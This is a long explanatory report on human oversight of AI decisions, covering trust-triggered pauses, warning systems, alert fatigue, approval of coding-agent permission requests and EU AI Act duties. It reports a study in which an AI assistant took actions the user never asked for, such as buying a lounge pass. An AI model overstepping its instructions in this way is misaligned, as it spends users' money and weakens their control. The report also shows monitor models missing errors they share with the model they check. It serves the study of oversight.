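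Both high and low trust in the AI predicted mistakes. When doctors and the AI disagreed, doctors with high trust switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher.

Srinivasan and Thomason tested pauses only on the science questions, with the 71%-accurate AI. They compared four conditions:

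- no intervention
- a forced ten-second wait after the AI's answer appeared, if trust was above 8
- a ten-second message that the AI was thinking, before its answer appeared, if trust was below 5
- both interventions, each at its own trust level

When trust was high, the forced wait reduced inappropriate reliance and improved final accuracy. When trust was low, the "AI is thinking" message had little effect on either. The written account gives no effect sizes or significance tests for these results, and each condition had only 30 people, so the results are best treated as preliminary.

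The difference may not be due to trust alone. People who waited after seeing the AI's answer could compare it with their own, while those who saw the message had already answered and had nothing new to examine. The message was also untrue, since the AI did no extra reasoning. A company that used it would be misleading its staff to try to increase their trust.

The experiment also had no group that paused on every question, so it doesn't show that a selective pause works better than a constant one. Srinivasan and Thomason made that comparison for counter-explanations, short texts giving reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. Showing these only when trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20% in high-trust cases across the three versions of the task. Showing them every time helped less. With the overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse with constant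 counter-explanations than with none.

A smaller test with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, gave people reasons to accept the model's answer when their trust was low and reasons to doubt it when their trust was high. The table covers cases where the person and the model had disagreed.

| | No intervention | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
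| Accepted wrong advice when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

This supports adjusting the message to the person, but the explanations gave people arguments as well as interrupting them. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from the information, as with the traffic light.

### Trust is a weak guide to error

High trust is a sign that a person may accept the next answer too readily, but not that the answer is wrong. In Srinivasan and Thomason's simulation, the AI was equally likely to be right whatever the person's level of trust. A pause at high trust could catch more mistakes because people were accepting more of them, but the AI's advice was right about as often in the paused decisions as in the whole task.

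That becomes a problem when the AI is very accurate. If it is right 95% of the time, an employee who trusts it is usually making a sensible choice, and about 95% of the pauses triggered by trust will interrupt someone who is accepting good advice. Srinivasan and Thomason note that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user.

A workplace tool would also need a way to gauge how much its user trusted it. Asking after every decision would add to the user's work, so the researchers tried to estimate trust from previous interactions. They tested five methods on 900 interactions, and none had an F1 score above 0.5 for identifying moments of high and low trust. The F1 score combines the share of real cases a method finds with the share of its flagged cases that are correct. A method that found half of the high-trust moments and was wrong in half of the cases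 it flagged would score 0.5.

Most companies could not do even that much, because the methods used records of whether the AI had been right, and participants learned the correct answer after each question. An employee who accepts an AI-written market analysis may not find out for months, if ever, whether it was wrong.

### False alarms and missed errors

A signal aimed at the AI's errors can make the break-even condition easier to meet, provided that it flags wrong advice more often than right advice. Let *h* be the share of wrong recommendations it flags, and *f* the share of right ones. A checkpoint on flagged cases improves overall accuracy if

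*h*(1 − *p*)*g* > *f* *p* *l*

where *p* is the share of all recommendations that are right, and *g* and *l* are now the gain on wrong advice and the loss on right advice among flagged cases. Compared with a checkpoint on every case, the required ratio of *g* to *l* is multiplied by *f*/*h*. A flag that appears at random leaves it unchanged.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A warning system flags 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones:

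| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 30 | 20 |
| AI right | 95 | 855 |

The system is six times as likely to flag a wrong recommendation as a right one, but 95 of its 125 flags are false alarms, and it misses 20 errors.

Suppose the checkpoint makes people 20 percentage points more likely to reject wrong advice and 5 points more likely to reject right advice. The table shows the expected results, assuming people treat unflagged cases as before.

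| Where the checkpoint appears | Extra errors caught | Right advice lost | Net change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 cases | 10 | 47.5 | −37.5 |
| 125 cases chosen at random | 1.25 | 5.9 | −4.7 |
| The 125 flagged cases | 6 | 4.75 | +1.25 |
| Flagged cases, if false alarms double | 6 | 9.5 | −3.5 |

Pausing only on flagged cases turns a large loss into a small gain, but a higher rate of false alarms is enough to turn that gain into a loss. The company can tolerate more false alarms if missing an error is more harmful than rejecting good advice. Targeting saves time either way. A two-minute pause would take just over four hours for the 125 flagged cases and more than 33 hours for all 1,000.

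Targeted warnings do not help people catch the errors that go unflagged. If people reject 40% of wrong advice without a checkpoint and 60% with one, they will accept 12 of the 30 flagged errors and 12 of the 20 unflagged ones, so half of the mistakes that get through will have had no warning.

People may also relax when there is no flag. If they reject only 30% of unflagged errors instead of 40%, they will accept two more errors, which is more than the gain of 1.25. But reassurance also helps if it makes people accept more of the 855 right recommendations without a flag. An increase of one percentage point would add about 8.6 correct decisions. On these figures, reassurance does more harm than good only if accepting wrong advice is more than about 4.3 times as harmful as rejecting right advice.

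*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that an AI's selectiveness affects whether people accept the advice it does give. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that advised on either all of them or only some. The researchers chose at random when the AI would stay silent and kept the quality of its advice the same. People who considered themselves knowledgeable still accepted more advice from the selective AI, while others tended to accept less.

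The advice in that experiment was always appropriate, so greater acceptance was useful. If the AI were less reliable, greater acceptance could increase over-reliance among confident users. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the higher acceptance to a lighter mental burden, since people had fewer recommendations to compare with their own judgement. Overloaded workers might welcome a selective warning system for the same reason, even if it chose the wrong cases.

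### Errors that other models share

The traffic light in Qazi's second trial may work less well in everyday use, because the researchers planted the errors in the advice that the rating models checked. When a model makes a mistake on its own, other models may make the same mistake and rate the answer highly.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models both answered wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model was used to grade others, it overrated less accurate models because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

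Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how much this matters. If two models accept false claims at rates *a* and *b*, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, they will both accept a false claim at the rate

*ab* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

For example, if each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same 1%. With a correlation of 0.25, about the average the researchers found in models' written verdicts, both will accept 3.25%. Agreement would then hide more than three times as many errors as someone who assumed independence would expect.

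Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on short factual claims. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes", up to 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false. Choosing models from different families did not reliably help. In one analysis based on the models' internal activity, it lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced the rate of shared mistakes only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

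These results come from simple claims and openly available models, so the percentages do not apply directly to medical advice from Claude, Gemini and GPT. Qazi's rule for a green light was also stricter than agreement alone. But the results are a reason to test any warning system on the AI's own mistakes as well as planted ones.

### Who gets flagged, and what people do next

An AI's own uncertainty can also trigger a warning, an approach that *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) calls selective friction. The person always sees the prediction, and a yellow flag appears if the model's uncertainty exceeds a chosen threshold. Uncertainty would be highest for a prediction the model gives a 50% chance of being right, and very low for one it gives a 99% chance. A wrong prediction gets no flag if the model's uncertainty is below the threshold.

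The person also has to decide how to respond to the flag. In Sargeant and colleagues' loan example, a lender may see the flag and still accept the AI's wrong prediction without thinking, or may take the flag as a reason to refuse an applicant the model had rightly considered low risk. They cite research by Angelova and colleagues in which most decisions to override a model were no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged.

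These mistakes may affect some groups more than others. Models tend to be less certain about groups that are poorly represented in their data, so applicants from those groups would receive more flags. If lenders wrongly refused 5% of flagged creditworthy applicants because of the flag, a group with twice as many of these flags would have twice as many wrongful refusals. A company that measured only average accuracy could miss this.

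Even when a warning is right, people may not act on it. In Kenya, the clinic network Penda Health uses a traffic-light tool called AI Consult, in which a language model checks the clinician's work. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain that green requires no action, yellow offers optional advice, and red opens a message the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. In their study of 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which supplied the model.

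The warnings were common. At the start of the study, 45% of visits in the AI group produced an initial red alert, and by the end 35% did. The researchers take the decline as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid the mistakes that triggered the alerts.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later reported a randomised trial of the tool in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in about 92% of cases. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts considered the clinicians' response justified in 28.4% of cases. The tool improved treatment plans and notes, but it did not significantly reduce treatment failure, which occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of other patients.

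In these clinics, most red alerts contained sound advice, but clinicians often didn't change what they did even after being made to stop and acknowledge it. The expert review covered only red alerts, so it cannot show how many mistakes received a green tick. To estimate that number, a clinic or company would have to check a random sample of unflagged cases. At the error rate in the worked example, a sample of 200 would contain about five mistakes the warning system had missed.

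## Drug alerts and coding agents: checkpoints repeated all day

Participants in most of the checkpoint experiments saw only a handful of prompts. At work, a checkpoint could appear dozens of times a day for years, and people may respond to it less and less, which is known as habituation. Alerts in electronic health records and permission requests from AI coding agents already appear that often.

Clicking through without reading can lead a doctor to dismiss a correct drug warning, or a programmer to approve a harmful command proposed by an AI. Only the programmer's mistake is over-reliance, because the doctor rejected good advice instead of accepting bad advice.

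### Reminders and drug alerts in New York clinics

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians' software showed two kinds of alert. Reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccine or a diabetes test, usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record. Drug alerts warned of an allergy or a risky combination of medicines. The clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts.

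Clinicians typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug alerts. Acceptance of drug alerts had little room to fall, so the reminders are more informative about what affects people's responses. For each additional reminder per visit, a clinician's acceptance rate was 30% lower (for example, 14% instead of 20%). About 26% of reminders had already appeared to the same clinician for the same patient that year, and for each increase of five percentage points in that share, acceptance was 10% lower. The number of visits a clinician handled in a year made no detectable difference.

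### Too many prompts or too many useless ones?

One explanation for these results is that clinicians are overloaded and lack the time or attention to pick out the useful prompts. Another is learned disregard, in which clinicians find that most prompts contain nothing new to them and stop reading them. A clinic could address overload by reducing the number of prompts or the amount of other work, but it would need better prompts to address learned disregard.

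The result for yearly visits is only weak evidence against overload, because a part-time clinician with 700 visits a year can be as rushed as a full-time one with 1,400, and Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure. The effect of extra reminders per visit fits both explanations.

The data on repeats point more towards learned disregard. When clinicians had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of its repeats. But these overrides can't explain the whole association between repeats and lower acceptance. Even if clinicians accepted only 12% of all repeats, a five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats would lower an overall acceptance rate of 20% by about half a point. That is a relative fall of roughly 3%, not the observed 10%, so clinicians who saw many repeats must also have been less responsive to reminders in general.

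Cause and effect could also run the other way. An ignored reminder will probably come back at the next visit, so clinicians who ignore more reminders may get more repeats and more reminders per visit. Nobody assigned the reminders at random, so the study cannot rule this out.

Ancker and colleagues also tested whether prompts lose their effect through exposure alone by following six newly introduced reminders. Only the flu vaccine reminder showed a fall in acceptance after an early peak, and many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by then. However, the clinics had used the same records system since 2003, so clinicians may already have been in the habit of dismissing reminders. They also cite a study by Embi and Leonard in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

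On balance, the New York data fit learned disregard better than a simple shortage of time. After a children's hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts, the share of alerts its pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%, which also fits learned disregard. Timing may also matter. In the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose.

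This could also happen to a reflection checkpoint that asks the same question every time. If the AI's output is usually sound, "What could be wrong with this?" will usually have no useful answer, and people may learn to type anything.

### What a 97% approval rate can hide

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval by default before it ran commands or modified files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the acceptance rate at 97%.

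Neither number proves over-reliance, because an acceptance rate does not show whether people rejected the right requests. Most requests may well be sound. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate AI reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI reports that this reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it reviews.

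To measure over-reliance, researchers need to know which requests people should have refused. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) scripted a day in which an AI assistant handled email and a trip to the airport. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

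If only 1% of requests had gone too far, people with the same two rates would have approved about 94% of all requests. People could therefore have an approval rate like Claude Code's and still catch most of the bad requests, although they would probably be less alert if bad requests were that rare. Some participants may also have welcomed unrequested help, since 30 of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight.

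Anthropic's own test had much worse results. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is far better evidence of over-reliance than the 97% approval rate, and the decline is what habituation would produce. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most prompts with an automated check. It does not report how many harmless requests the testers refused, so nobody can calculate whether the prompts met the break-even condition.

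The wording of the prompts may explain part of the gap between the two experiments. Yan's participants read plain descriptions that included the amount of money or the recipient, while programmers often see only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that prompts played a part in 31 of them by not explaining a command's effect on files. Someone who can't tell what a command will do has little reason to study the request, however much time they have.

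People who see fewer prompts do not necessarily answer them more carefully. Yan had another group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask, or must never act. These participants saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but their rate of blocking overreach was about 20 percentage points lower than that of participants who approved every action individually. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, and when the assistant asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 67% of the time. They felt no less in control than the others.

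### Careless reviewers or better code?

Longer-term evidence comes from people who review finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written changes to open-source software over seven months. They approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes to the same projects did not rise, so the increase was not just a result of reviewers becoming more lenient in general.

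Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely cause, because reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code just as closely. That argument is weak, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults also has less to comment on. All four main coding agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. To distinguish carelessness from earned trust, they would need to count the bugs found after approval.

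Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. About a third of those asked about permission requests said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved requests by default. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. These figures are self-reported.

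Deadlines can override that caution. One interviewee, with three hours to deliver some code, said "I'm not going to read anything" and planned to test the result and ship it. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish. If workload creep leaves more people rushing, they will pay less attention to permission requests while the number of requests grows.

### From approving to watching

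Experienced users may have shifted their oversight from approving each action to interrupting the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) finds that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent work without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, stops to ask something, or is stopped by the user.

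Anthropic concludes that new users approve each step, while experienced users watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents mid-task. Someone who reads the agent's plan, follows its progress and tests the result could oversee it better than someone who clicks "approve" 200 times.

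However, the two trends could come from different people. Users who approve everything automatically might seldom interrupt, while others account for the increase in interruptions. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance. And many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. The largest group, 32%, supplied missing technical information or corrections.

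Watching an agent also protects people only if they notice the problem in time. A programmer can undo a bad edit after the agent finishes, but may not be able to recover a deleted database. The flight simulator experiments suggest that people with other tasks are poor at noticing such failures, and anyone running several agents at once has other tasks. Salerno and colleagues found that 40% of respondents let agents run with little active monitoring.

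Researchers could test whether watching works by planting harmful actions in experienced users' sessions and comparing those who approve each step with those who watch. They would have to measure how many of these actions each group stopped before any damage occurred and how much useful work it interrupted.

People seem to look harder at larger units of work. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may not judge plans better, since a plan gives them more to disagree with, but the gap suggests that asking once about a plan gets more of a response than asking about every command.

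### Thirty seconds, 200 times a day

Frequent pauses take up a lot of time, even when people take them seriously. Anthropic says that permission prompts can require "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. The table shows how much time a 30-second pause on each decision would add.

| | 10 decisions a day | 200 decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time per day | 5 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
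| Time per five-day week | 25 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Share of an eight-hour day | 1% | 21% |

At 200 decisions a day, the pauses take up more than one working day a week. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and the pauses would equal about 42% of that time. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each prompt, which would come to 27 minutes a day at 200 prompts a day.

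Someone who is already overloaded has no spare time for these pauses. A person who makes 200 decisions in eight hours has 2.4 minutes for each. With a 30-second pause added to every decision, only about 165 would fit into the day, and the other 35 would have to wait until the evening or the next morning. If all 200 had to be done within the eight hours, the person would have 1.9 minutes to read each output and decide, about a fifth less than before, so a checkpoint meant to improve oversight could reduce the time available for it.

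The benefit may also shrink as the day goes on. Suppose 1% of the 200 requests are dangerous, and people catch 17% of the dangerous ones in the first 50 requests and 5% in the rest, roughly as Anthropic's testers did. They would stop one dangerous command about every six days. If the pause doubled both rates, they would stop one more in the same period but spend about ten hours waiting. The wait could be worthwhile if the command would have destroyed a company's customer records, but not if it would have deleted a file that someone could restore in a minute.

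Interface experiments give little reason to expect that people will stop noticing the extra effort. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, gave 24 people six versions of a chatbot that slowed or limited each exchange. One hid the reply and uncovered it for only 15 seconds at a time. All six increased workload and the time people took, but their effects on how much people remembered were less consistent. The tasks were short, so the experiment cannot show whether people would tolerate such a chatbot for a week.

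Pauses take much less time per extra catch when they are limited to a few risky decisions. If a person paused for 30 seconds on only ten requests a day, one of which was dangerous, and the pause raised the chance of catching it from 17% to 34%, each extra catch would take about half an hour of pausing. Identifying those ten requests is difficult, as it is for any targeted warning. But if a company were willing to use 100 minutes of an employee's day for pauses, the employee could spend ten minutes on each request, long enough to open the files and check what the agent is about to change.

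## The European Union's legal duty of human oversight

Companies can mostly decide how often a programmer must approve an agent's commands. They will have less freedom when they use AI for hiring, lending or public benefits in the European Union. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems in these and other areas it classes as high-risk. But the two articles that set out this duty don't set a minimum review time per case or require anyone to show that reviewers catch the AI's mistakes.

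### What providers must make possible

Article 14 of the Act applies mainly to providers, the companies that develop AI systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for its users to carry out, or both. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it.

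The provider must enable the people who oversee the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

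The clause on automation bias requires providers to help people stay aware of the tendency, but learning about it only partly protected the students in Skitka's simulator. The clause also covers only over-reliance, so a warning that made people reject good advice as well as bad could still satisfy it.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate.

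Suppose each of two officers would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, only 9% of false matches get past both. If the same faces tend to fool both officers, with a correlation of 0.5 between their mistakes, 19.5% get past. The officers therefore need to work independently, especially since a second crew member did not reduce errors in Skitka's simulator. Requiring two confirmations also loses more true matches. If each officer independently rejects 5% of them, nearly 10% are lost.

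### What deployers must do, and when

The Act calls organisations that use high-risk systems "deployers", and the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out their own duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system helps make decisions about people in one of the Act's listed high-risk areas, the deployer must tell those people that it is being used.

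These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. The National Law Review reports that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment, education and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery. The later date would probably apply to a tool that suggests BI-RADS categories to radiologists.

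Systems already in use may have more time to comply. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 for their existing high-risk systems, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) still lists that month as a milestone.

Technical standards and official guidance could make the duties more specific, but delays in producing them were among the reasons for the postponement, according to the law firm CMS. The European Commission had proposed linking the start date to the standards. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the final law dropped this link, so the duties will apply on the fixed dates even if the standards are late. Organisations might then have to work out for themselves what effective oversight means.

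### Sixty benefit claims a day

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Suppose a caseworker must review 60 AI-scored claims in a 7.5-hour working day, or one every 7.5 minutes. A routine claim takes 5 minutes. A claim that the AI recommends refusing takes 20 minutes, because the caseworker has to read the original documents and perhaps phone the claimant.

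If the AI recommends refusing 15 of the 60 claims, the work takes 525 minutes, but the caseworker has only 450. The caseworker could meet the quota by cutting each check of a recommended refusal from 20 minutes to 15. If the AI recommended refusing 30 claims, only 10 minutes would be left for each of these checks.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 clearly forbids this quota. Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, but that freedom is for carrying out the provider's oversight measures, and a court could decide that "necessary support" includes enough time. A caseworker also can't make much use of the authority to override a score without time to find out whether the score is wrong.

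If the provider's instructions require reviewers to read the original documents before refusing a claim, an agency whose quota makes that impossible would probably breach its duty to follow those instructions. But providers may hesitate to specify slow procedures for a product they sell as a way to save time.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and official guidance requires any human involvement to be more than a token gesture. A caseworker who accepts scores just to keep up with a quota might not meet that standard.

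### Would a written reason be enough?

The agency might require the caseworker to write a reason for each decision. This could be one of the measures a provider builds in or specifies under Article 14. But it would not satisfy the law by itself, because a caseworker can write a reason without understanding the system or having the authority to overrule it.

Writing also takes time. Unless the agency lowered the quota, one minute of writing per claim would leave 6.5 minutes for everything else.

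Some agencies require staff to give a reason only when they override the algorithm, which makes agreement the easiest option and could increase over-reliance. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, students had to give reasons for both accepting and rejecting suggestions, and they accepted fewer flawed ones. The agency could require a reason and a supporting document for every refusal, whatever the AI recommended. This would make it harder to refuse a claim on the score alone and give the claimant something specific to challenge.

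### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) of the University of Michigan argues that such rules assume abilities people have not been shown to have. He examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents from around the world, including the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

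Green finds that most research contradicts the assumption behind all three approaches. People struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and their overrides often make decisions worse. London police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several US jurisdictions have often overridden algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

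Green also criticises guidance that treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the human review is not real. If an AI is right about 95% of yes-or-no decisions, a reviewer who overrides 10% of them must be wrong in at least half of those overrides. An agency that set a target for disagreement could therefore introduce errors in order to make its reviews look independent.

The argument also concerns blame. After facial recognition led to the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the companies behind the system blamed its operators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose to use the system were more responsible than the officers. Similarly, Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion"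 when critics raised concerns.

The AI Act partly avoids this problem by placing the duties in Articles 14 and 26 on providers and deployers instead of individual reviewers. That does not stop an agency from disciplining a caseworker who misses an error under an impossible quota. Green would hold staff less accountable when their managers had no evidence that the staff could do the job.

Green wants institutions to prove that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. An agency would first have to justify using one at all. It would then test how people work with the algorithm, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use it. The agency would publish its justification and seek approval from the public or an elected body. It would keep monitoring how staff responded to the system once it was in use.

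For the benefits system, the agency could run such a test by planting known errors among realistic claims and having caseworkers review the claims at the planned quota. It would count both the errors they caught and the correct recommendations they rejected. Articles 14 and 26 do not require such a test. Deployers have to monitor how the AI system operates, but a system can work as designed even when its reviewers approve everything.

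The main drawback of Green's proposal is delay. An agency's existing decisions may be slow or unfair, and claimants would lose out if the agency postponed a tool that improved those decisions. However, Green's test compares decisions made with and without the algorithm, so a clearly better system should pass. Green also calls forcing functions promising and cites a child welfare agency whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The evidence better supports testing each arrangement than assuming that all of them fail.

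### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's research centre has tested whether human review prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to repay. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

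Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, and 477 had a "generic" AI that used applicants' gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The other 474 had a "fair" AI that ignored both traits. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make participants more selective. They followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one and rated the two as equally fair. They did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI's recommendation was strongest, they chose the applicant it favoured only about 55% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

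Without AI, participants tended to prefer women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI turned it into a bias against women. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), finds this reversal among male participants. The generic AI also made participants less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI did not stop German participants from favouring Germans.

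The table shows how well the chosen applicants performed, and how well those the AI recommended would have done.

| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid on a loan of 100 units, participants' choices | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Repaid on a loan of 100 units, AI's choices | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Correct sums, participants' choices | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Correct sums, AI's choices | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

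Access to AI did not improve participants' choices, and they would have done better by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow algorithms, rather than automation bias. The AI's advantage may be overstated, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants. But the results suggest that reviewers can reject an AI's useful advice while still absorbing some of its bias.

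Human review may still have reduced the discrimination, because participants followed the generic AI so loosely that their decisions probably contained less of its bias than automatic acceptance would have. Their pay also depended only on how the chosen applicants performed, so they had no financial reason to pass over a good prospect for the sake of fairness. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants generally put their employer's interests first and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A caseworker whose manager counts only completed claims has similar priorities.

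The experiment had no checkpoint or quota, so it cannot show whether a pause would have helped. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that organisations need to monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions instead of relying on individual reviewers. The benefits agency could compare refusal rates for similar claims from men and women after the caseworkers' review, because testing only the AI would miss any bias the caseworkers added.

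### Review for reasons other than accuracy

Human review may be worth having even if it does not make decisions more accurate. Green sets out much of this case, despite opposing the current policies. Some decisions need ethical judgement or attention to a person's circumstances, and people can find being judged by an algorithm dehumanising. Automated decisions can also leave people without notice or a real chance to challenge the result. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, similarly treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, and notes that the EU's Court of Justice has linked fairness to human intervention in automated decisions.

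For example, a claimant may have missed a deadline because they were in hospital. The AI may have applied the rule correctly, so an accuracy measure would show no error. A caseworker could still hear the explanation, decide whether it justifies an exception, and take responsibility for that decision.

This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't justify every kind of review. A caseworker who spends a few minutes on a score and never hears from the claimant offers little dignity and no way to contest the decision. A right to human review after a refusal offers more, but Green points out that it leaves the person already harmed to seek the review, and they may not know about the right or be able to use it. Telling claimants that the agency uses AI, as Article 26 requires, helps only if they can reach someone with the time and authority to change the result.

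The agency could make that time by changing which claims people review. If the AI approved the 45 favourable claims without a caseworker, checking the 15 recommended refusals for 20 minutes each would take 300 minutes and leave 150 for hearing from claimants. The agency would still need to check a sample of the approvals for wrongful payments and make sure data protection law allowed it to automate them.
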